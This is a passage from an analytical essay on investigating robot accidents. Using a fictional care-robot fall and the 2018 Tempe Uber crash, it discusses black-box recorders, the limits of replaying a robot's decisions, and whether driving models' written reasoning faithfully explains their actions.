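But the limit works only if the assumptions behind it hold. On ice, with a friction of 0.1, the same car at 38 km/h needs about 62 metres to stop. Designers can allow for ice once they have thought of it, but they would not have set a limit on the colour of the paint until accidents had shown a need for one. A limit that covers every possibility may also leave a robot of little use. To be sure of stopping for a child who steps out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead, even on a wet road, the car would have to pass every parked van at about 16 km/h. Most cities would probably find that too slow on main roads. Whoever chooses a higher speed accepts a certain risk to children for the sake of shorter journeys. That is an ethical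 decision, though different from those in the Moral Machine, and people can make it in advance using accident statistics.

It is easier to limit what a robot does than what it fails to do. Weak motors keep Irene's robot from crushing her hand, whatever its program computes, but they can't limit how long she lies on the floor. The handwritten program waited until its estimate that she was on the floor passed 0.8. Its engineers could add a rule that the robot must call for help if the estimate stays above 0.3 for two minutes and nobody answers. That rule would have brought help at about 2:12 instead of 2:50, even though nobody had foreseen her fall, but it would also cause false alarms for some heaps of laundry. A model checker could prove that the program always follows the rule, but not that the estimate is right. If the camera were dirty and the estimate were only 0.2 while Irene lay on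 the floor, the robot would follow the rule and call nobody.

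## What a recording can and cannot preserve

If a dirty camera keeps the robot's estimate at 0.2 while Irene lies on the floor, people can find out why the robot called nobody only if it stored data that night. The number 0.2 alone would not be enough, but a stored image might show the smear on the lens. Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that robots carry a recorder that continuously stores sensor readings and relevant internal states, like an aircraft's flight recorder. They argued that the recorder would be critical for discovering how and why a robot caused an accident, and that robots are unlikely to win public trust without one.

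### The ethical black box

The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues published in 2022 would have a recorder store the robot's sensor readings, its motors' commanded and actual positions, and its decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Each entry has a date and time. Another entry identifies the robot and its manufacturer and gives the name and contact details of the person responsible for the robot.

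The suggested default is to store motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten. The recorder also stores each user command when it is given. Once the memory is full, each new entry overwrites the oldest. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues note that a robot that answered "Why did you just do that?" from its own recorder would break this rule. The draft also allows the recorder to be a program inside the robot's controller. Such a program sends no commands, but it uses processor time that other programs may need.

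Nearly all the fields for operational data are optional. This is partly unavoidable, since a robot without infrared sensors cannot log infrared readings, but it means that an entry with a time, a checksum and little else would meet the draft's requirements. The checksum, a number computed from the rest of the entry, reveals accidental damage, but someone who alters an entry can compute a new checksum to match.

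*Robot Accident Investigation* is more demanding. Its example is Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. Pepper's recorder should ideally keep both the raw sound from the microphones and the speech recogniser's transcript. An investigator could then tell whether Irene's robot misheard her or heard her correctly and did the wrong thing.

The recorder mainly serves investigators. In *The infrastructure of life part 2* (Robohub, 2017), Winfield lists five groups who need to understand a robot in different ways: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and the wider public. Investigators need logs of exactly what happened before and during an accident.

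### How far the flight recorder is a good model

Like a flight recorder, an ethical black box would sit in a rugged case, timestamp each entry and keep only the latest data. An aircraft's recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, but a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. If Irene's robot kept 30 seconds, it would lose nearly all of the forty minutes. If it kept 17 hours and nobody switched it off, it would start overwriting her refusal of the medicine at one o'clock the next afternoon.

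The comparison with flight recorders is weaker for deciding what to record. Flight recorders date from 1958 and at first stored little more than navigation data and the movements of the controls. Those on modern aircraft store over 1,000 quantities. Makers of home robots have no comparable history to learn from, and homes differ far more than cockpits do.

Aviation also has people whose job is to interpret the data. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues point out in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* that in aviation it takes an investigation, not just a recorder, to discover why an accident happened. The first national agency for air accidents dates from 1915. *Robot Accident Investigation* found in 2020 that no framework existed for robots that work among people, so Irene's daughter would have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill.

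A robot's decisions are easier to record than a pilot's because the robot's recorder can store the output of each step that led to a decision. A flight recorder can store how a pilot moved the controls but not what she was thinking.

Better recorders would still leave gaps, for these reasons:

1. A robot's sensors register only part of what happens around it.
2. The robot cannot keep everything that its sensors register and its programs compute.
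3. Somebody has to choose what it keeps before an accident shows what investigators need.
4. Running the program again on the stored data need not reproduce what the robot did, so replay cannot be relied on to fill the gaps.

After some accidents, investigators will therefore have questions that they cannot answer from the record. Premise 1 would hold even if a robot stored every reading and every computation. The other three premises explain why it will not store them all and why investigators cannot always work out what is missing.

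### What the sensors miss

A robot's recording is unreliable if its sensors are damaged. In the fictional case of Rose, the cleaner had regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly impaired its sensors. The recorder held erroneous readings and no entry for the fall. The investigators learned about the disinfectant by asking the cleaner about her routine.

They also had to explain why the robot never raised the alarm. They used why-because analysis, in which investigators arrange the facts in a graph of causes and check, for each link, whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. The graph includes events that should have happened but did not, such as the alarm. A recorder alone cannot identify these missing events, because somebody has to know what the robot was supposed to do.

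A record can also be consistent but wrong. If the wheels of Irene's robot slip on a rug, its estimate of its own position may be off by half a metre, and every later position in the log will contain the same error. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026), which plans a fleet of robots that collect data, addresses this by adding an optical system outside the robot and storing that system's measurements as the true positions. This is practical in a laboratory, but few people would install such a system in a hallway. More sensors would narrow the gaps in the record but not close them, because each sensor has limited range and precision.

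### What the memory can hold

*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls for logging all the data from a robot's run, ideally without loss, so that people can study a failure later without the stress of supervising the robot at the same time. But a home robot runs day and night, and its camera alone produces too much data to keep.

An uncompressed colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels takes three bytes per pixel, or 6,220,800 bytes. At 30 images a second, this comes to about 187 megabytes a second, or about 16 terabytes a day. The table compares this with two options that take less storage. One is ordinary compressed video at 5 megabits a second. The other is the draft standard's default of one image every ten seconds, assuming 307,200 bytes per image as in the standard's example.

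| What the robot stores | Data per day | How long one terabyte lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Every image, uncompressed | 16 terabytes | 89 minutes |
| Compressed video | 54 gigabytes | 18 days |
| One image every ten seconds | 2.7 gigabytes | About a year |

Video compression saves space by discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to notice, such as faint differences between dark areas. This works for many purposes, but in Irene's hallway the robot had only those faint differences to go on. Its program used the original image, while investigators would see only the compressed one.

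If the robot saves one image every ten seconds, a one-second fall has about a one in ten chance of appearing in any of them. The robot would still have about 240 images of the dark shape on the floor from the next forty minutes. These would show how long something lay there, but probably not how it got there.

Storing the program's computations can take more space than storing the camera's video. If a learned controller computes ten million intermediate numbers ten times a second, at four bytes each, storing them takes 400 megabytes a second, more than twice as much as the uncompressed video. Engineers normally discard these numbers because they can compute them again from the image, but this works only if they have the original image and the computation gives the same result.

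Cheaper memory may not make a full recording possible, because makers may also add cameras. The reference robot in *The Robot Data Factory* already has four cameras, which together produce seven streams of images and depth measurements. It also has a laser scanner and an arm that outputs its state 1,000 times a second.

### Choosing before the accident

Since a robot cannot keep all its data, its makers decide in advance what to store. They can foresee much of what investigators will want. Salvini and colleagues report a survey about an imagined case in which an empty driverless car hits a girl, Molly, and nobody sees it happen. Most respondents wanted the car to store data such as the time and place of the collision, whether and when it had recognised her as human, and whether it had tried to reduce the harm. Of those asked, 73 per cent expected software that could not recall such data to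 be banned from driving.

Other causes are harder to foresee. If people trip over a dark grey robot in unlit hallways, a log of its decisions will contain nothing unusual. A record of the lighting level would help, but engineers would store it only if they already suspected that lighting mattered.

Many recorders save memory by keeping data permanently only after a trigger, such as a collision. Suppose Irene's robot saves the last 30 seconds whenever it calls for help. On the night of her fall, it would save the half minute before 2:50 and lose everything that explains the delay. An hour of compressed video takes only about 2.3 gigabytes, so the robot could easily store a longer recording, which would solve this problem. But its designers would have to anticipate that the robot might detect a fall forty minutes late, and if a dirty camera stopped it from calling at all, it would save nothing.

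The people who choose what is recorded may also have an interest in the result. Salvini and colleagues repeat a warning about cars that monitor drivers for sleepiness. A manufacturer that wants to limit its liability could set the alarm to go off at the first sign of drowsiness. After a crash, the log would contain a warning that the driver had apparently ignored, and a court might not realise how sensitive the alarm was.

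### Running the night again

Investigators can often do without many of the missing computations by feeding the stored sensor readings into a copy of the program and watching it make the same decisions, but they need more than the readings to do this.

A robot usually runs several programs at once, which send each other messages. Suppose one program estimates from the images how likely it is that Irene is on the floor, and another checks the latest estimate every half second and decides what to do. An estimate of 0.81 arrives two milliseconds before one of these checks, so the robot calls the centre. In the replay, the same message arrives three milliseconds later than it did that night, so the decision program uses the previous estimate, 0.79, and the robot drives closer instead of calling. Both programs have worked correctly, and every stored reading is the same.

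Delays of this size are common. Smitterberg and Chen (2026), in *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree Go1*, measured them while using a laptop to record data from a four-legged research robot. The median gap between new reports of the robot's state was 20 milliseconds, and 98.8 per cent of the gaps were between 15 and 25 milliseconds. The log recorded when the laptop detected each report, not when the robot produced it, so the times included delays in the network and the laptop. An engineer who replayed such a log by its time stamps would reproduce the laptop's timing, which may differ from the timing inside the robot.

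The order of additions can also change a result, because computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller. But a learned controller adds up millions of products, and fast processors often split a sum into parts and combine them in whatever order they finish, which can vary from one run to the next.

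Rounding would not have mattered on Irene's night, because the learned controller's scores, 0.55 and 0.45, were much too far apart for it to reverse their order. It could matter when two scores are almost equal, as they were for the small robot that turned back and forth between two others in danger.

Once a robot's actions in a replay differ from its original actions, the stored data soon stop being useful. If the robot originally stayed put but drives closer in the replay, the next stored image still shows the hallway from the original position. Investigators then have to simulate what the camera would have seen, using assumptions they cannot check against the recording.

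Engineers can prevent much of this. They can log the order in which each program received its messages, and they can force the additions into a fixed order, although that slows the computation. They can also keep a copy of the exact program, but a controller that learns at run time needs a new copy after every change. The draft standard has an optional field for the robot's version, such as the fourth version of the Nao. It has no dedicated field for the state of a learned program, although manufacturers may define their own. Replay is therefore difficult and sometimes expensive, but it is logically possible for a machine whose designers prepared for it.

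### Recording a home

Irene may not want a complete record. A recorder that keeps raw sound also keeps her phone calls with her sister, and one that keeps images may show her on the way to the bathroom. Her visitors may not know that the recorder exists.

Data that a household collects for one purpose can be used for another. Salvini and colleagues discuss the use of consumer devices as evidence in court, and mention that Amazon refused in 2017 to give police the data from a murder suspect's Echo speaker. Such a refusal protects the owner's privacy but may also keep investigators from learning what happened. If Irene's daughter asks for the night's recording, the company could also cite privacy, though it might have other motives for withholding it.

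One compromise is to store the robot's interpretation and delete the image. The log would then contain "person on the floor: 0.2" and no picture of Irene in her nightdress. But if the interpretation was wrong, investigators would have nothing to check it against. Blurring the image has a similar problem, because investigators might not be able to tell the smear on the lens from the blurring.

Overwriting the data after an hour protects Irene's privacy better than keeping them for a year. It would also have preserved enough to investigate her fall if the call at 2:50 had stopped the overwriting. But if her daughter noticed a bruise two days later, the relevant data would already be gone. People can reasonably disagree about how much of that risk to accept, and Irene might prefer a robot that is harder to investigate. Her privacy would be a reason not to store everything even if storage were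 free.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a timeline drawn from the car's logs, which this table condenses:

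| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Alternates between the last two predictions |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
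| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; alarm sounds and system plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was steadily crossing the road. This mattered because 2.6 seconds before impact the car was about 50 metres from her and, by a rough calculation, could have stopped in about 42 metres within the system's own braking limits.

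The camera recorded a darker road than a driver would have seen. In the video, the pedestrian becomes visible about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who went to the site at the same time of night found that people could see considerably further than the video suggested. Someone who had only the video might have reached a different conclusion.

The records also helped establish what the operator was doing. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. According to the tablet's log, she had not touched it in the last 19 minutes. Video from inside the car showed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the drive, and looking down there 23 times in the last three minutes. The console was outside the camera's view, so investigators checked the phone's use against records that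 the police had obtained from video-streaming companies.

Because of a communication delay, the NTSB could not tell from the logs whether the car had begun its gradual slowdown before the operator took the wheel. At most 0.18 seconds were in doubt. Even the hardest braking the system allowed would have slowed the car by less than 3 mph in that time, so the answer would hardly have changed the account of the crash.

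The NTSB got the data from Uber, whose conduct it was investigating. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary of the relevant events and, on request, a playback of the sensor data. Investigators could check part of this against the Volvo's own control modules, which held only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and the two sources matched. A limited second recorder can therefore be valuable as a check on the first, even when it adds little new information.

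But relying on a collision trigger would have been risky. The Volvo's restraint system counted a loss of 7 mph within one second as a sudden deceleration. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the woman, and 0.7 seconds later it was travelling at 37 mph. A recorder that saved its data only after a 7 mph loss within one second could have missed a fatal collision.

Uber later ran the sensor data through a newer version of its software and reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The stored data can support a claim about when braking would have started, but they cannot show directly what would have happened next, because a braking car would have been somewhere else and received different readings. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Volvo faced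 a similar problem when it simulated how that braking would have performed, and had to assume ideal sensors and try 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The record was good enough for the NTSB's purposes. The agency, which does not assign blame, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The logs provided the sequence of events, but much of the other information came from people and documents. For example, a log can show that the system held back braking for one second, but Uber had to explain that its engineers had added this delay because they were worried about false alarms.

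Tempe was also a favourable case because Uber had fitted the car with many sensors and regularly reviewed its recordings to improve the software. A company that sells home robots at a low price has less reason to record so much.

### Forty-nine missing seconds

In February and March 2026, Smitterberg and Chen made 51 recordings with their four-legged robot solely to collect good data, and nobody was hurt. New data stopped arriving for 10.5 seconds in one recording and 49.4 seconds in another. They could not tell whether the network had lost the data or the robot or laptop had stalled, because that version of their program had not stored the counters for received reports and errors.

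The program had space for the few counters that would have narrowed down the cause, but it didn't store them. It wrote a row of data every two milliseconds, although the robot sent a new report only about every 20, so 90.3 per cent of its 1.6 million rows repeated the row before. The current version skips the repeats and stores the counters, which is an easy change now that the need for it is known.

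It still writes to the disk only once every 500 rows, or about every ten seconds. If the program crashes, it can lose up to the last ten seconds of data before the crash. Writing more often would reduce the possible loss but increase the computer's workload.

If the robot had injured somebody during the 49 seconds, the log would have been nearly useless for finding out why. Nobody can judge a record's usefulness by its size or by the share of time it covers. In the staged accident with a wearable robot, Winfield and colleagues logged only 12 values once a second, and a fault left them without readings from the wearer's muscles. The volunteers who investigated had two questions about the wearer, one of which was why he had later been hurt while lifting a box. Every value in the log had dropped to zero at that moment, so they concluded with high confidence that the device had lost power, which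 was the failure the organisers had planned.

The investigators also asked whether he had pushed a colleague during an earlier scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that he had not. But they could not be confident without the muscle readings, and a quick shove might in any case have fallen between two readings a second apart.

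## Why a complete record is still not an explanation

Suppose the log of Irene's robot contained every sensor reading and every number that the learned controller computed between 2:10 and 2:50. At a hundred million numbers a second, the controller would have computed about 240 billion. An engineer could follow the computation step by step, down to the two scores that were no use to Irene's daughter, and still not know why the robot waited.

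### Why this and not that

People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. The daughter may be asking why the robot waited instead of calling, why it waited instead of driving closer, or why it called at 2:50 instead of at dawn. "Because Irene moved her arm" answers only the last question. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), which presents a dataset of people's questions to robots, found an explicit contrast in 28 per cent of the why-questions, such as "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?" For the rest, whoever answers has to work out which contrast, if any, the person has in mind.

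"Why" can also ask for either a cause or a purpose, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes as "how come?" and "what for?". The survey *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) cites this distinction and treats purpose as particularly important. But a stated purpose, such as "to spare the call centre a false alarm", may describe only what the developers wanted and may not correspond to anything in the controller.

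An answer to a contrastive question usually implies a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. If the robot waited, rather than called, because the hallway was dark, then it would have called in a brighter hallway, other things being equal. The log from that night contains no bright hallway, so engineers have to test this claim by running the controller on an image it never received.

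### Two explanations of one night

The robot called at once when given a brighter image, so the engineers concluded that it had been unable to make Irene out in the dark. They may be wrong. If most of the shapes in dark hallways during training were harmless, and the developers penalised needless calls, the controller may have learned to wait whenever a hallway is dark, however clearly the camera shows who is lying there. This explanation fits the log equally well, and it also predicts that the robot will call when the whole image is brighter.

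To separate them, the engineers can edit parts of the stored image and run the controller again:

| Change to the image | Poor-view explanation predicts | Night-time explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten everything | Call | Call |
| Brighten only the shape on the floor | Call | Wait |
| Brighten everything except the shape | Wait | Call |

They also need a control, because a brightly lit woman in a dark hallway is an odd picture and the controller might respond to any bright patch. They should brighten an equally large patch of bare floor and check that the robot's behavior doesn't change. If the robot waits after both partial edits, neither change is enough alone and each explanation is partly right.

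The care company can use the result to choose a fix. A better night camera would help if the robot waits because it has a poor view, but the developers have to retrain it if it waits because it is night. A hallway lamp would help in either case, so the daughter could leave one on, see the robot behave well for a year, and still have the wrong explanation.

Engineers cannot settle this from the 240 billion numbers alone, because the numbers have no labels. One of them may have been high because the shape looked like a person, or because the scene was dark. To find out which, engineers have to run the system on other images and observe the same number.

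### What a short answer leaves out

Even if the tests favour the poor-view explanation, "It could not make her out in the dark" leaves out the penalty for needless calls, the complaints that led the care company to ask for that penalty, and the carpet that muffled the thud. The robot might have called if any of these had been different. A short answer for the daughter mentions the darkness because she can do something about it, while an engineer would want to hear about the penalty.

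*Building Bridges for Better Machines* (Speith, 2023) lists comprehensibility, assessability and fidelity among the criteria for a good explanation. Comprehensibility and fidelity can conflict. The short explanation "It waits when the hallway is dark" might match what the controller does on 90 of 100 test nights, and one with ten pages of exceptions might match it on 99. Only a description equivalent to the controller would match it on every possible night, and nobody knows how to write one for a large network that a person could read. The short explanation can leave causes out without harm as long as the daughter doesn't rely on it in a case it doesn't cover, such as a fall behind the sofa with the lamp on.

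### Explanations that only satisfy the listener

An explanation is faithful if it names the real causes of the action, and plausible if the listener finds it satisfying. If a home robot said "I did not want to wake her" at two in the morning, the explanation would be plausible even if nothing in the robot's controller had to do with waking anyone.

Plausibility is easier to measure. *Explainable Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2022) recruited 50 people online, excluded 17 who failed a check, and asked the rest to choose the best robot response to questions such as "Why will you move to the sink?" Their choices show which kind of answer people prefer, but they don't show whether the answer is true, because people would also choose between two false answers.

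Some explainers are plausibly faithful because of how the robot works. *WHY* (2017) describes a system that answers "Why did you do that?" for a robot that navigates buildings. The robot's controller consists of small modules, each with one aim, such as getting close to the target or keeping far away from obstacles. The explainer takes the aims of the modules responsible for a choice and fits them into sentence templates. Because the same modules chose the action, the explanation includes at least some of the action's real causes. An explainer for a learned controller can't work this way, because the controller has no such modules.

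*Explain Yourself* (2018) presents a system that explains an underwater vehicle's behaviour and can also give more than one possible cause. When a user asked why the vehicle was spiralling up, the system replied that it might be fixing its position by GPS or moving to a safe depth, each with medium confidence. When the user asked again, the system confirmed the GPS fix with high confidence. On another occasion, it explained that the vehicle was not doing a GPS fix because it was not allowed to during that part of its route. Two possible causes marked "medium confidence" would help Irene's daughter more than one fluent sentence.

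### Dividing a decision among its inputs

For learned controllers, engineers often use feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a decision. One popular method, SHAP, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation among players.

Here is the calculation for Irene's robot with invented numbers and two inputs, the brightness of the image and the time on the clock. The score for calling would have been 0.85 on a bright afternoon, 0.60 if only the image were dark, and 0.75 if only the hour were late. On the night of the fall, when both were true, it was 0.45. Darkness lowers the score by 0.25 if we change it first and by 0.30 if we change it after the hour, so its share of the drop is the average, 0.275. The late hour's share is the average of 0.10 and 0.15, which is 0.125. The two shares add up to 0.40, the whole difference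 between the afternoon and the night.

The daughter cannot tell from these precise-looking figures whether a dim night light would help, because the formula used only the scores in full daylight and full darkness. At light levels between those two, the score could be anything. A dim light might even produce a lower score than darkness, if it casts a shadow across Irene.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. It covers methods that are complete (the shares add up to the whole difference) and linear (the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate shares). SHAP is one of them. If the model may be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet, such a method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The theorem does not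 show that SHAP misleads people about every model. Bilodeau and colleagues add that once people have defined exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods. For example, the engineers can edit a night light into the image and see whether the robot calls.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when inputs vary together, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking leaves no pair of inputs undecided. In the training data for Irene's robot, for example, hallways are dark late at night. Two training runs could therefore produce controllers that perform equally well, although one relies mainly on darkness and the other mainly on the clock. A faithful ranking has to put darkness first for one controller and the clock first for the other, but a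 stable ranking has to be the same for both. Calling the two inputs tied would avoid this conflict, but the ranking would then be incomplete.

One option is to group correlated inputs instead of ranking them against each other. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that standard attribution fails on correlated inputs even for extremely simple functions, but proves a positive result for methods that attribute decisions to groups of inputs. Such a method could correctly report that "night" lowered the score by 0.40, but this would not help the engineers decide between the camera and the clock. Investigators with one particular controller could still change the clock, leave the image alone and see what happens.

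### The text a model writes before it acts

Many recent robot and driving models generate written reasoning before they act, for example that a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk and the car will therefore slow down. This reasoning may be a poor explanation of the action, even though it is in plain English and comes first. The model usually computes the action from the camera images and other data as well as from the text, so the text may have little effect on what the robot or car does.

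Researchers can test this in the same way as the two explanations of Irene's night. Suppose the robot wrote, "The person is resting, so I will wait." They replace that sentence with "The person has fallen, so I will call", keep everything else the same, and run the model again. If the robot still waits, the sentence did not determine its choice.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models on about 50,000 samples from recordings of real traffic. A model trained to write reasoning scored 92.56 out of 100 for its planned path over the next three seconds, and one trained without reasoning scored 92.58. When the researchers replaced the decision in the text with an incompatible one from another scene, the score was 92.39. A model that received no camera images scored 92.92, but one that lacked the car's speed, recent path and navigation goal scored 54.56.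 When the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, the model in every sample they inspected gave correct reasons for going one way and then planned to go the other.

Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product and does not cause the plan. That is convincing for these models, but the test evidently required little understanding of the scene, since a model could score 92.92 without images. The reasoning might matter more where speed and recent path predict the next three seconds poorly.

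### Matching is not causing

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared what released driving models wrote with what they did in a simulator. Of these models, ORION wrote the text that best matched its actions near obstacles and signals. The researchers then took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. They repeated this with the words in random order, and again with only the word "depicts", repeated. The table shows how often each text shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds, and by how much on average.

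| Text given to ORION | Steps with a shorter plan | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text from before braking | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| "Depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

ORION's text affected how the car drove, but not through its meaning. The text and the actions matched because both depended on the same images. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a "faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. By that definition, ORION's gap would be fairly small, even though its text does not explain its driving.

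Another model, Alpamayo 1.5, produced text that often matched its actions less well but influenced them more. When the researchers inserted text describing a car ahead on an empty road, the model drove 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it would have with its own text. When they inserted text describing a clear road, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it always stopped with its own text. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Nguyen and colleagues caution that Alpamayo had not trained in this simulator, so it may have relied on the text more than it would on a real road. They therefore treat the measured effects as an upper bound.

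A log of what the models wrote and did would have led investigators to trust ORION's text and doubt Alpamayo's. They had to intervene to find out which text influenced the model's actions through its meaning.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models on recorded scenes. They changed the meaning of each text, measured how far the planned path moved, and subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. They then compared the result with the movement caused by blanking the cameras. For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning had 14 to 19 per cent of that effect. For ORION and AutoVLA, the average was about 3 per cent, whereas deleting the text or replacing it with filler had almost 16 per cent. This casts doubt on a simpler test in *Fast ECoT* (2025), which cuts a robot arm's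 reasoning short and treats a larger change in the action as a sign of faithfulness, because the arm may be responding to the missing text rather than to its content.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each car's planned path matched the direction given in its text. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, although changing the meaning of its text hardly moved the path. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than a coin toss. That figure may understate how often the path matched the text, because the researchers looked only at the side on which the path ended. A car that edges right within a lane that bends left can end up on the left.

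In another test, the researchers edited the camera images to erase an object that a model had named in its text. The new text no longer mentioned the object, so the models' descriptions depended on the images. But the new path did not always follow the new text.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, instead added hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. They counted how often a model both recognised the hazard and changed its path for that reason. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 4.6 per cent of cases, and a model they had trained to keep its text consistent did so in 7.6 per cent. These figures are a rough guide at best, because another AI model judged the answers and none of the tested models had been trained on generated images.

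Foutter and colleagues also proved that if a model computes its action entirely through its text, then the scene, description, justification, decision and path must all be consistent with one another. The proof assumes a perfect judge of consistency. The converse is false, because a model can write consistent text and compute the path in some other way. Investigators can therefore treat an inconsistency as evidence that the text is unfaithful, but finding none does not show that the text is faithful.

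### When the text does drive the action

Other experiments found that a model's reasoning text strongly influenced its actions. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing a model's reasoning with incorrect text cut its score for navigation decisions from 72.14 to 11.84 per cent. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated robot-arm test in which only language determined the goal. Supplying the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success lost to a wrong instruction.

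The results are compatible because the models and tasks differ. One likely reason the results differ is how much each model can learn from other inputs. Song's models could plan well from the car's speed and recent path, while the scene alone did not determine which task the robot arm should do. If that is right, we cannot say in general whether robot models' reasoning is faithful. The evidence is also narrow. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) notes that the Alpamayo family is the common testbed for studying whether driving models' reasoning is faithful.

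Developers also have a reason not to base a robot's actions on its written reasoning. Lin and colleagues found that models trained to choose an action first and explain it afterwards did better at driving and handling objects than models that reasoned first. An explanation written afterwards cannot have caused the action, though it may still describe the causes correctly. If more developers adopt this order, robots may act better but give explanations that need more checking.

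### People cannot fully explain themselves either

A night nurse who waited forty minutes might sincerely give a reason that had little to do with her delay. Salvini and colleagues note that human witnesses can lie or misremember, and that nobody can observe their thoughts. Demanding a complete explanation from a robot would be unfair when no person can give one.

A robot's behavior can be much easier to explain than a person's when the question is specific, such as whether the robot would have called if the image had been brighter. With a good record and a preserved copy of the robot's program, engineers can rerun the same night many times and change one detail each time, which they cannot do with a nurse.

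But the engineers still have to choose what to test. If they can switch 20 details of the night on or off, there are about a million combinations, and running them all at ten a second takes 29 hours. With 40 details, it would take about 3,500 years. They will therefore test the causes they suspect and may never test the one that mattered.

A court needs no special equipment to cross-examine a nurse. Salvini and colleagues point out that challenging a robot's account takes an expert on that model, which can be slow and very expensive, and that the manufacturer that could help may be a party to the case. They also warn that a judge may believe a robot too readily because people are known to misremember. However well engineers explain the robot's delay, it will wait again in the same conditions until somebody changes its controller, whereas a nurse who realises that she mistook the thud for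 the upstairs neighbours will probably get up and look next time.

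## Who answers for an action that cannot be fully traced

Suppose the engineers never determine why Irene's robot waited, and that she broke her hip when she fell and grew dangerously cold during the forty minutes on the floor. Her daughter may want somebody to blame, or money for her mother's care. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) treats these as separate problems. There is a responsibility gap when nobody had the kind of control over an autonomous system that would make them deserve blame for the harm it did. There is a liability gap when injured people bear the losses themselves because nobody has to compensate them, and a country can close this gap while the responsibility gap remains.

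### Matthias's argument

The debate goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. Machines that learn while they operate sometimes do things that their makers and users could neither predict nor prevent.
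3. Nobody else had enough control over those outcomes either.

It follows that nobody is responsible for those outcomes.

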